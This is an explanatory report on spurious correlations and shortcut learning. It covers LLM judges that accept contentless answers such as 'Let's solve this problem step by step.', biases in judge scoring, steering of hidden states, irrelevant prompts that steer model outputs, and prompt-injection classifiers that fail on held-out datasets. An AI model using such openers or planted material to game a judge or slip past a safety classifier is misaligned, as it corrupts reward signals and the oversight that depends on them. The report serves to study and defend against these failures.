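The wording of a response matters for some judges. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted a comma as a correct answer 0.3% of the time and "Let's solve this problem step by step." 53.6% of the time. But Qwen2.5-72B accepted all ten responses on at least 77% of those questions, so no particular phrase can explain its errors.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. Such a judge would neglect the core feature, the content of the response. To test this, they gave the judge only the response and the reference answer, without the question. Qwen2.5-72B's average rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

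Making the judge reason before its verdict did not reliably fix the problem either. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning and took the majority of five verdicts, the average rate across the benchmarks fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Agreement with human graders gave little warning of any of this. The researchers measured it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

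κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ measures agreement beyond chance, so if two graders agree on 95% of answers and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. On 500 ordinary answers, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o agreed with the human verdicts almost equally well, with κ of 0.88 and 0.90. But averaged over all five benchmarks, Qwen2.5-72B accepted contentless responses 66.8% of the time and GPT-4o 14.6%.

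Automated search can also find biases that are particular to one judge.

### Training a judge to reject empty answers

To fix the weakness, Zhao and colleagues started with an existing set of 160,000 graded answers. They took 20,000 of its questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. These sentences typically introduce a solution without giving one, so they labeled them all NO. They then trained two judges, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on the combined 180,000 examples and called them Master-RMs.

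None of the ten test responses appeared in the added examples. The smaller judge accepted them 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% in the worst case, while the larger judge accepted them 0.8% and 5.4% of the time, respectively. The smaller judge's κ with human graders was 0.90, so it had not simply learned to reject more answers.

However, the 20,000 examples account for only part of the improvement. An earlier judge, Multi-sub RM, was trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model on only the original 160,000 examples. Its average rate was 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model, although it also used a different prompt. Adding the 20,000 examples reduced the average to 0.1% and the worst case from 11.5% to 2.9%. Multi-sub RM's κ with human graders was 0.91, so the extra robustness came with almost no loss of agreement.

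Qwen2.5-72B, the judge that had failed in the collapsed run, labeled the original data. Multi-sub RM mostly did not learn the same failure, presumably because few of the answers it was trained on were empty.

The repair deals with one kind of bad answer. Zhao and colleagues did not test phrases that usually come late in a solution, such as those announcing a check of the work, and they leave these to future research. They also did not test whether the Master-RMs favor long or confident answers, and a reward model trained against one bias can still rely on another.

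### Length, authority and other people's opinions

Most real answers have some content, so biases that shift the score of a complete answer may matter more in practice. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures seven of them. The researchers took answers to 4,500 questions and, for each bias, made a favorable and an unfavorable version of every answer. For example, they added a note that 92% of reviewers found the answer helpful, or that 87% found it unhelpful. Seven judges scored the answers from 1 to 10.

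An unbiased judge would give the altered answers the same average score as the originals. The table shows the average change in score for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the more biased judges.

| What the added material concerned | Favorable version | Unfavorable version |
|---|---|---|
| Other reviewers' opinions | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| The author's social identity | −0.19 | −0.94 |
| Authority, such as academic citations | +0.02 | −0.79 |
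| Length | +0.16 | −0.60 |
| Whether someone had revised the answer | +0.78 | −0.57 |
| Which model wrote it | +0.01 | −0.38 |
| Tone | +0.17 | −0.07 |

In all seven judges, unfavorable material lowered scores much more than favorable material raised them. The average penalty ranged from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. GPT-4.1 showed no clear bias in the favorable direction.

An attacker could try to raise the score of their own answer by claiming that it had been carefully revised, which worked on Llama 3.1 8B. The larger effects would help only an attacker who could attach material to a competitor's answer.

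Some of these changes in score may also be reasonable. If 87% of reviewers found an answer unhelpful, that is some evidence against the answer, and a judge that can't check the claim might sensibly give the claim a little weight. An invented citation arguably makes an answer worse. The clearest faults are score changes caused by added material that is unrelated to quality, such as the author's social identity.

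In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested how length and confident tone affect five open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, when they judge pairs of summaries. In most experiments, the same model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither should win. Padding one summary with redundant text shifted the verdicts towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points, and so did rewriting it in a more assertive tone.

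Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency made both effects slightly larger. Tapwal and colleagues think an assertive tone earns extra credit on criteria such as fluency. A stricter procedure reduced the shift to at most 2 points. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion, with supporting quotations, and then had to score the summaries from those notes alone.

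Ties probably explain little of that improvement. With hidden labels and no padding, judges using the stricter procedure called 82% to 94% of near-equivalent pairs a tie, which left fewer preferences for padding to skew. But judges asked only to consider the four criteria also called about 71% to 84% of the pairs a tie, and padding shifted their verdicts the most. Judges given neither instruction almost never declared a tie. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so small differences between the judges may be noise.

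A judge's accuracy doesn't show which biases it has. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 types of bias and separately measured their accuracy on the unaltered answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a susceptibility score, where higher is worse, of 22.1 for one type of bias and 1.7 for another, yet its accuracy on the unaltered answers was higher for the first type (87.8%) than for the second (79.3%).

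### What happens inside a biased judge

Xu and colleagues also looked inside the judges for the source of these biases. Each layer of a language model produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the next layer uses. The researchers compared the hidden states for the original and altered answers and found that each type of bias tended to shift them in a few characteristic directions.

To test whether these shifts affect the score, they changed the hidden state at one layer while the judge was running:

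h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original hidden state, v is the direction associated with a bias, and α sets the size and sign of the change. Adding v to the hidden state of an unaltered answer lowered its score, much as the unfavorable material had. Subtracting v from the hidden state of an altered answer brought its score back close to the original. Random directions of the same length had less than about a tenth of the effect.

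This is stronger evidence than feature attribution because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the result. It shows that the direction is enough to produce or undo the bias but, as they point out, not that the judge normally arrives at a biased score this way. They ran these steering experiments on three of the unfavorable biases and analyzed the hidden states of three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

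The directions also help predict bad verdicts. A simple linear model used them to predict when unfavorable material would lower an answer's score by at least one point. On three benchmarks it had not seen in training, it had an AUC of 0.82, compared with about 0.63 for a language model that saw only the text. The AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. A company with access to its judge's hidden states could use this method to monitor the judge.

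### Irrelevant prompts

Language models can also depend on irrelevant features when they answer questions themselves. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) looked for instructions that had nothing to do with a task but still changed how a model performed it. They tested four models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on seven benchmarks. They filtered out any prompt that mentioned the task's subject or how to solve it, which left prompts describing things like a persona, a ritual or a style.

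Prompts chosen to raise accuracy did surprisingly well. The table compares average accuracy with the best of seven standard prompting methods and with PromptWizard, which writes a prompt for each task.

| Model | Best standard method | PromptWizard | Irrelevant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
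| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% |

Other prompts steered the models towards particular outputs. On the multiple-choice benchmark OpenBookQA, an irrelevant prompt made Qwen3.5-27B choose option A 99.9% of the time, compared with 89.9% for a direct instruction to pick the first answer. For OLMo 3 7B, the figures were 73.7% and 24.4%.

The option-A prompts may not have been irrelevant, however. The researchers built them around the theme of being first, which hints at the desired answer. When they used gibberish instead, Qwen3.5-27B chose option A only 56.7% of the time on another benchmark, GPQA, compared with 99.7% for the readable prompt. Gibberish raised this model's accuracy on GPQA as much as readable text did. The prompts' meaning therefore seems to have affected the preference for option A but not the accuracy gains.

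The results for arithmetic are weaker still. Prompts meant to make the models give prime numbers succeeded between 14.4% and 15.4% of the time on all four models. Such similar rates suggest that about 15% of answers to these questions would be prime without the prompts. When instructed directly to give primes, Qwen3.5-27B did so 65.7% of the time.

These prompts would also be hard to use in an attack. The researchers needed labeled questions to find them, and the prompts transferred poorly between models. With one prompt, OLMo 3 7B scored 89.7% on GSM8K, but the two smallest models scored less than 38%. The researchers also used the prompts as model instructions, which a product's developer normally controls. They leave open whether similar text could work when an attacker hides it in a document.

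### Sentence patterns that stand in for topics

Irrelevant prompts are found by search, and it is often unclear why they work. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) starts instead with a possible cause in the training data. It studies sentence patterns, which are sequences of parts of speech, such as an adverb followed by a verb and a proper noun. If questions about geography usually have one pattern and questions about food another, a model might use the pattern to decide what a question is about.

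A pattern τ is spuriously predictive of a topic d when P(τ | d), its frequency within the topic, is much higher than P(τ), its frequency overall. The ratio of these two frequencies also appears in the PMI formula for finding giveaway words.

The researchers trained OLMo 2 models on 21,606 examples in which each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern. They then changed the wording, or used a pattern that belonged to another topic. The table gives the share of correct answers for the largest model, with 13 billion parameters.

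| Wording | The topic's own pattern | Another topic's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

Replacing key words with their opposites barely changed accuracy, but borrowing another topic's pattern cut it by more than half. The two smaller models also did much worse with a borrowed pattern. Still, the pattern alone was not enough to keep accuracy high, since random words reduced it to 13%.

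The evidence from models without this special training is mixed. When the pattern came from another topic, OLMo 2 7B's accuracy with synonyms fell from 85% to 48% on classifying tweets as positive or negative, and from 61% to 46% on a version of the SNLI task. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy didn't change on the tweets and fell only from 84% to 81% on the SNLI task. Shaib and colleagues also found signs of the dependence in GPT-4o and report that this dependence can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests.

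### Confident errors

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that flagging a model's low-confidence answers often fails to catch those that rely on a spurious feature. They created profiles of 20,000 fictional people. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined a fact such as birthplace, and otherwise the researchers chose the fact at random. They then trained small language models on some of the profiles and asked about people the models had never seen.

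The right response to these questions was "I don't know". Some standard detectors could pick out invented answers from the model's uncertainty or its hidden states when ρ was zero, but most failed when ρ reached 0.9. Training the models to answer "I don't know" also worked less well as ρ rose, and models with 1 billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

A simplified mathematical model helps explain why. Suppose 99% of the labels within some region of inputs are +1 and 1% are −1, so the average label is 0.98. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model with enough training data gives an output close to 0.98 for any new input in that region, even if it fits every training example exactly. Any detector that flags outputs below a fixed threshold, such as 0.9, will not flag these outputs. The proof covers a type of model that approximates very wide neural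 networks, not language models as companies train them.

The confidence in this example is reasonable, because the guess would be right 99% of the time on similar data. The guess fails when someone asks about an exception, or deliberately chooses one. Confidence reflects how reliable a feature was in the training data, so it doesn't indicate whether an attacker has changed that feature.

The researchers also tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models on factual questions. They could not control what these models had learned, so they measured how often the names in a question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. The models were more confident and more consistent when the names often appeared together. The researchers measured only confidence and consistency for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. For the two smaller models, most detectors were barely better than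 chance on the questions with the most overlap. Names can appear together because of a real connection, so these results are weaker evidence than the experiment with fictional people.

### Models released in 2026

Most of these results come from older or smaller models. The newest judge Zhao and colleagues tested dates from May 2025. The newest judges Xu and colleagues tested, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-14B, date from April 2025. The largest model in the study of irrelevant prompts has 27 billion parameters.

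*Reliability without Validity*, an audit from June 2026, includes judges built on newer models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It examines whether judges favor longer answers or answers in a particular position, which are different faults from accepting an empty answer. One of its datasets, RewardBench, lists the better answer first in all 2,981 pairs. A judge that always chose the first answer would score 100% on it, so the researchers shuffled the order.

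The older results don't show that newer or larger models will be safer. GPT-4.1 was the least biased of the seven judges that scored altered answers. But Llama 3 70B accepted more responses with no content than the 8-billion-parameter version, and Claude Sonnet 4 did worse than the older GPT-4o on the two harder mathematics benchmarks.

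## Why does a high score on held-out data not reveal the weakness?

Suppose a malware detector uses two yes-or-no features of a program file. The core feature records whether an automatic check finds harmful instructions in the code, and it matches the correct label for 90% of files. The spurious feature records whether the file lacks the kind of text found in commercial software, and it matches the correct label for 95%. Among malicious files, and also among harmless ones, errors in the two features are independent. The held-out test set has 10,000 files, half of them malicious.

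The best way to combine these features is to weight each by its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is how often the feature is right. The core feature gets ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20, and the spurious one gets ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94. The detector adds a feature's weight if the feature points to malware, subtracts it otherwise, and reports malware if the total is above zero. Because 2.94 is larger than 2.20, the total follows the spurious feature whenever the two disagree, so the core feature never changes the answer. This two-feature model scores 95%, while a model using only the core feature would score 90%.

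The table shows what happens to the 5,000 malicious files.

| Spurious feature points to | Core feature points to | Malicious files | Caught by two-feature model | Caught by core-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | Malware | 4,275 | 4,275 | 4,275 |
| Malware | Harmless | 475 | 475 | 0 |
| Harmless | Malware | 225 | 0 | 225 |
| Harmless | Harmless | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 5,000 | 4,750 | 4,500 |

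The two-feature model also raises half as many false alarms, 250 compared with 500. A developer who had only these results would choose it.

Now an attacker adds commercial text to every malicious file without changing the harmful code. The two-feature model's detection rate falls from 95% to 0%, while the core-only model still catches 90%. The test set contained 250 malicious files with such text, and the two-feature model missed all of them, but this lowered its accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points.

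The attacker doesn't need to alter every file to make the core-only model the better choice. If a share q of malicious files carries the added text, the two-feature model's accuracy is

0.475 + 0.475 × (1 − q) = 0.95 − 0.475q,

where the first term comes from the harmless files and the second from the malicious ones. This equals 0.90 when q is about 0.105. The ranking therefore reverses once the attacker has manipulated about 10.5% of malicious files, or 526 of the 5,000.

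### Why the test score looks good

One reason a high score can hide the weakness is that the training and test data share the correlation. In the test set, the spurious feature points to harmless and the core feature to malware in 700 files, of which 475 are harmless and 225 are malicious. Calling them all harmless is right 68% of the time, so it is the best guess the two-feature model can make on this data. A larger test set from the same source would have about the same proportions and give about the same score.

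Averaging over the test set also hides failures on rare combinations. If the spurious feature predicted the label correctly 99% of the time, the model would score 99%, and only 50 malicious files in the test set would reveal the problem. A stronger correlation therefore raises the score and leaves less evidence of the weakness, without making the attack any less effective.

Worst-group accuracy would expose the failure by scoring those files separately, but the tester has to know which feature to sort by and have enough files in the group. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the rarest groups in most of the datasets had only two examples in the validation data, which developers use to choose between versions of a model. Because a model can get two examples right by luck, the validation scores overestimated performance on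 the test data and sometimes led to the wrong choice of settings.

Even a test set with plenty of rare combinations stays the same whatever model the developer trains, while an attacker looks for the features that a particular model relies on. If the developer replaced the commercial-text feature with a different spurious one, the attacker would manipulate the new feature, and the old test files would include no examples of that manipulation.

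Researchers have developed methods to predict how well a model will perform on data from a different source, but *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods fail on datasets where the groups come from a strong spurious correlation. The methods worked much better when applied to one category at a time, which removed the correlation.

### Models that tie on the test

In the example so far, the more vulnerable model has the higher score. If the core feature were also right 95% of the time, a model that follows it and a model that follows the spurious feature would both score 95%, and nothing in the test results would separate them. If the attacker then added commercial text to all malware, the first model would still catch 95% of it and the second would catch none.

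D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could return many models with about equally good held-out scores. They distinguish this from a structural conflict, where the best-scoring model has to use spurious features, as in the original version of the example. Retraining should reproduce the fault if the cause is a structural conflict, but if the cause is underspecification, the fault can depend on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which is the number that determines a model's random starting weights and the order of its training examples.

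To show this, the researchers trained 50 copies of the image network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the standard test was almost useless for predicting its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

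Pixelation damages the whole picture, so this experiment provides little evidence about spurious features in particular. A second experiment, with the language model BERT, is more relevant. The researchers trained five copies of BERT from scratch, then trained each one 20 separate times, with different random seeds, to work out which person a pronoun refers to. The 100 resulting models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate.

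The researchers then gave the models sentences in which grammar and meaning determine the answer, but a model could instead guess from the gender usually associated with a profession. The correlation between a model's preferences and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models with nearly the same test accuracy differed a lot in how much they relied on the stereotype, and their accuracy gave almost no indication of which relied on it more.

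D'Amour and colleagues also analyzed a simple network mathematically. For one trained copy, they could choose a small, fixed change to all inputs that roughly tripled its error, as an attacker might. The same change had very little effect on another copy with the same test error but different random weights. No single set of altered test inputs would reveal the weakness in both copies, because each is vulnerable to a different change.

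An attacker who studies one copy of a model may therefore learn little about another, unless the weakness comes from training data that both copies share, as with the word "nobody" in natural language inference models.

### Artifacts in security datasets

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked 30 papers from the field's four leading conferences for ten common pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. Unrepresentative data affected 90% of the papers at least partly. Spurious correlations were clearly present in 20%, but the reviewers often couldn't tell whether a paper had them, because many papers didn't try to explain their models' decisions. More than half failed, at least partly, to consider how an attacker might respond to the model.

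Arp and colleagues then measured the effect of some of these pitfalls. Researchers who study Android malware often collect apps from several stores, and most of the harmless ones come from Google Play. But about 70% of the apps flagged by at least ten virus scanners come from Chinese stores. A classifier can therefore score well by learning to recognize the store.

The researchers built two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores to one and 1,000 from Google Play to the other. They trained and tested classifiers on each, using the features of the detectors DREBIN and OPSEQS.

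| | DREBIN, Chinese-store malware | DREBIN, Google Play malware | OPSEQS, Chinese-store malware | OPSEQS, Google Play malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| Share of malware caught | 96.4% | 84.6% | 88.3% | 73.4% |

The DREBIN classifier missed about 118 more of every 1,000 malicious apps, but its accuracy fell by only 1.4 points because ten out of eleven apps were harmless. The address play.google.com was one of its five strongest signs of a harmless app. Malware that gets into Google's store may also be harder to recognize, which could explain some of the drop.

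Another case is VulDeePecker, a neural network for detecting vulnerabilities in source code. It receives only the first 50 tokens of each code snippet, with numbers replaced by generic labels. It had an AUC of 0.984 even though, for some snippets, this input makes it impossible to tell whether data will fit into the memory reserved for it, which is what the network is supposed to detect.

A much simpler classifier, which counted short sequences of tokens, had an AUC of 0.986. At the same rate of false alarms, it caught 96.3% of vulnerable snippets, compared with 81.8% for VulDeePecker. A simple model can do better by using legitimate clues, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the clues are spurious. But together with the missing information, it suggests that a model can score well on the dataset without analyzing what the code does.

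The clearest example comes from methods that identify who wrote a piece of source code. They are usually tested on entries from a programming competition, where many contestants paste the same personal template into every entry, including parts they never use. Arp and colleagues removed the unused code from the test files, and the accuracy of two leading methods fell by 48%. When they also removed it from the training files and retrained the methods, accuracy was only 6% to 7% below the original. The methods could have learned to recognize an author's style from the start, but they could score well on the ordinary test by relying on unused code that appeared in both the training and test files.

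### Rebalancing the data

The obvious remedy for an artifact in a dataset is to balance it across classes. In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) tried this with packing, which compresses or encrypts a program without changing what it does. Malware authors use packing to hide their code, but many legitimate companies use it too.

The researchers built six datasets of 8,792 Windows programs. All the malware was packed, while the share of harmless programs that were packed rose in steps from none to all across the datasets. They trained a neural network on each dataset, fitted a simple decision tree to the network's predictions, and examined the tree's most important features. Each network's accuracy was above 90%.

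When the training set contained no packed harmless programs, the most important feature was usually the text string "QQSV". It appeared in 3,018 of the 4,396 harmless files and in fewer than 400 of the malicious ones. The string is a common sequence of machine instructions read as text. Microsoft's compiler produces that sequence in ordinary programs, and packing hides it.

After the researchers added packed harmless programs, the string lost its importance, and another artifact, byte patterns from digital certificates, replaced it. These patterns remained the most important features even when every program in the dataset was packed. XGBoost, a different type of classifier, showed the same shift.

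Mohammed and Zhang estimate that 85% to 90% of the important features had nothing to do with malicious behavior. The estimate depends on their judgment of each feature. A certificate is arguably decent evidence that a file is harmless, since legitimate companies sign their software, but a pattern of bytes doesn't show whether the signature is valid. They also did not alter any files to see whether the classifier's answer changed, so their findings don't show how easily an attacker could exploit these features.

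### The same data, split differently

Encrypted traffic classifiers try to identify the app or service behind an internet connection without reading its contents. They use what remains visible, such as the size and timing of packets, the small units in which data travels. In *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026) changed only how they divided one such classifier's data between training and testing.

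The experiments used two public datasets. The 5G Traffic dataset has 75 recordings, each of a single app. CESNET-QUIC22 covers four weeks of traffic from a national research network. The table shows the classifier's macro-F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found for each class, then averages the results over the classes. A perfect classifier scores 1.

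| What training and test data could not share | 5G Traffic | CESNET-QUIC22 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing kept apart (random split) | 0.992 | 0.781 |
| Recordings, or days for CESNET | 0.567 | 0.780 |
| Servers | 0.637 | 0.588 |

In the 5G data, knowing which recording a sample came from is enough to know its label. A simple decision tree given only the recording's identification number scored 0.983 with a random split. The main classifier wasn't given that number, but the packets in one recording probably have enough in common to identify it. On the CESNET data, splitting by day, time or user address made no difference, and only testing on new servers lowered the score. A researcher who copied the strict split from one dataset to the other could therefore miss the problem.

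Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut in Generalization*, varied how many of the internet addresses that sent the test traffic also appeared in training. Accuracy was 32 to 33 points higher when all of the addresses appeared in training than when none did. After the researchers hid the addresses and other identifying fields, the gap was only about 8 points.

Hiding suspicious fields one at a time often has less effect. In *Bias in the Shadows*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) searched 19 traffic datasets for fields that were strongly associated with the labels but had no obvious connection to the task. Internet addresses and port numbers, which direct traffic to the right program on a machine, came up in all three kinds of task they studied.

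They then blanked out or scrambled these and other fields in six datasets. On one dataset of VPN traffic, blanking out addresses and ports reduced a neural network's accuracy from 88.5% to 83.1%, and scrambling them reduced it to 78.2%. Most of the other changes had small effects, and some raised accuracy slightly. But small effects are not very reassuring, because several fields can carry the same information. In one of Yu and colleagues' experiments, a classifier that used only the destination port lost 48 points when the split kept related packets together, yet removing that port from the full classifier lowered its score by only 0.1 points.

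### Leaving out whole datasets

Companies that build products on language models often use a separate classifier to catch malicious prompts, including instructions hidden in emails or web pages and attempts to get around a model's safety training. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested such classifiers on 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious.

The classifiers were linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the numbers in a language model's hidden state. Fomin first evaluated them with five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data randomly into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 in this evaluation and 0.997 on the official test sets that came with six of the datasets.

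Fomin then used leave-one-dataset-out evaluation (LODO), which trains a classifier on all the datasets except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. The AUC fell to 0.912, meaning that the probe ranked a harmless prompt above a malicious one in 8.8% of random pairs, up from 0.4% in cross-validation. Three other language models showed the same pattern.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, whole datasets left out |
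|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Results for individual datasets varied widely. The Llama probe caught 90.8% of the prompts in AdvBench but 42.8% of those in HarmBench, though both consist of direct requests for harmful material. It caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which are hidden in the output of software tools, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of them.

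The way researchers assemble such collections helps explain the high cross-validation scores. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. Based on the published sizes and proportions, a rule that identified each prompt's dataset and always gave that dataset's more common answer would be right about 90% of the time. The rule would be no help with a dataset outside its training data.

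It is also easy to tell which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained a classifier to do this, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. The classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, ideally with each number standing for a single concept. Accuracy was 89.1% with the original hidden states.

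The single-class datasets are only part of the explanation. On five datasets that each had a reasonable mix of malicious and harmless prompts, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower when Fomin left the dataset out.

To find out which features depended on particular datasets, Fomin defined a retention score:

r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j

Here w_j is the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) is its weight when dataset i is removed. If a feature has a weight of 2 in the full probe but 0.06 after one dataset is removed, its retention is at most 0.03. A retention near 1 means the weight shrinks little, if at all, whichever dataset is removed. A negative retention means removing at least one of the datasets makes the feature count as evidence for the opposite answer.

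Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this definition, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features in the Llama probe were shortcuts, as were 22 of 50 for Gemma. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. For Llama, a cutoff of 0.3 would give 7 shortcuts and one of 0.7 would give 28. A valid feature can also have low retention. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that correctly detects that attack will lose its weight when that dataset is left out.

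Removing the 14 shortcut features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. When he removed the 16 directions in the hidden state that best identified the dataset, performance on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, compared with 0.02 points for random directions. The information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack.

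*False Sense of Security* (2025) offers more direct evidence that such probes rely on surface patterns. One probe was 99–100% accurate on four sets of malicious prompts. When the researchers controlled for surface patterns, its accuracy fell to 18–37%. The probes had mostly learned typical instruction phrasing and trigger words.

### How much of the gap is ordinary distribution shift?

A model can do worse on new data without relying on anything spurious, and the size of the drop doesn't show whether the core feature or the spurious one became less reliable. In the two-feature example, if files from a new source have code that is harder to analyze, so that the core feature is right only 80% of the time, the core-only model falls from 90% to 80%, while the two-feature model stays at 95%. If instead the new source's malware contains commercial text as often as its harmless files do, the spurious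 feature is right 50% of the time, so the two-feature model falls to 50% and the core-only model stays at 90%.

Several of the gaps above probably mix the two. Some apps in the 5G dataset have only one or two recordings, so a split that keeps each recording on one side can also keep a whole app on one side. In one split, the classifier learned the "metaverse" category only from the app Zepeto and then had to recognize Roblox, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. Failing at that task would be weak evidence of a shortcut.

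Fomin's results have the same problem, because leaving out a dataset can also remove a type of attack. Accuracy on the two datasets of harmful requests was 71.1% when he left them out one at a time but 44.6% when he left them out together, so new content clearly matters. The pooled AUC also combines scores from separately trained probes, whose scales may not match. The best threshold for calling a prompt malicious ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another.

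The overlap experiment by Yu and colleagues separates the causes better, because hiding the identifying fields removed roughly three quarters of the gain from shared addresses. The rest of the gain could come from other traces of the same machines or from ordinary differences between them.

Yu and colleagues also point out that tests that alter only the test data can mislead. When they replaced internet addresses with zeros in the test traffic, two neural networks lost 11 to 13 points. Both recovered almost all of that loss after training on traffic with the same zeros, so they had not needed the addresses. But a third network, ET-BERT, was still 47.1 points below its original score after such training.

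The result after retraining is more useful to a researcher studying what a model could learn, but the original drop matters more to someone defending a finished model, because an attacker changes the inputs, not the model. Likewise, the tools for identifying programmers could do nearly as well when trained without the templates, but anyone who removed a template from a file could still have caused errors in the versions trained with them.

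A small gap in leave-one-dataset-out evaluation doesn't prove safety either. Fomin says the method doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt, and underestimates the problem when the datasets were collected in similar ways. If commercial text were equally rare in every collection of malware, the two-feature detector would score 95% on each left-out dataset, and an attacker could still reduce its detection rate to zero by adding that text.

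## Which tests do reveal it, and what do they miss?

A tester who already suspects that the two-feature malware detector treats commercial text as a sign of a safe file can test for this directly. Otherwise, the tester needs other methods, and a clean result from those is weaker evidence that the detector has no such problem.

### Scoring each group separately

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds to study worst-group accuracy when the background is the spurious feature. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training images appeared over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. ResNet-50 was 97.3% accurate on average but only 60.0% in its worst group.

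Waterbirds on land count for only 1.2% of that average, so it reveals little about accuracy in the worst group. When the researchers stopped training after one pass through the data, average accuracy was only 3.5 points lower, at 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. In a second task, a network that recognized blond hair in celebrity photographs scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% in its worst group, with groups defined by hair color and gender.

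A tester usually has to collect the rare groups on purpose. A thousand test images drawn in the same proportions as the Waterbirds training set would include about 12 waterbirds on land. If the network got seven of them right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on such images would run from 28% to 85%. Sagawa and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds in the test set.

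The result also depends on how the tester defines the groups. For MultiNLI, the researchers sorted examples by whether the hypothesis contained "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The worst group scored 65.7%, against an average of 82.5%. But a model could do well in every group while relying on other words, like "sleeping" and "cat", which were giveaways in the similar SNLI dataset.

A low score in one group doesn't prove that the model depends on the feature, because the group may be harder or the model may have seen too few examples of it. An insertion test deals with this by comparing each input with a copy that has the feature added.

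### An insertion test, step by step

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used an insertion test to confirm that the networks in their experiments had learned a planted feature, such as a hospital's tag on X-rays of children's hands. Their "spurious score" is

SC = P( the model answers j after the feature is added | it did not answer j before ),

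where j is the class associated with the feature in training. They called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85 and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every feature they tested. Those cutoffs suited an experiment that needed clear cases. A company should worry about rates well below 0.1, because an attacker can try many inputs and use the ones that work.

Suppose a company suspects that its malware detector trusts text from computer games, as Cylance's did. The numbers in this example are invented.

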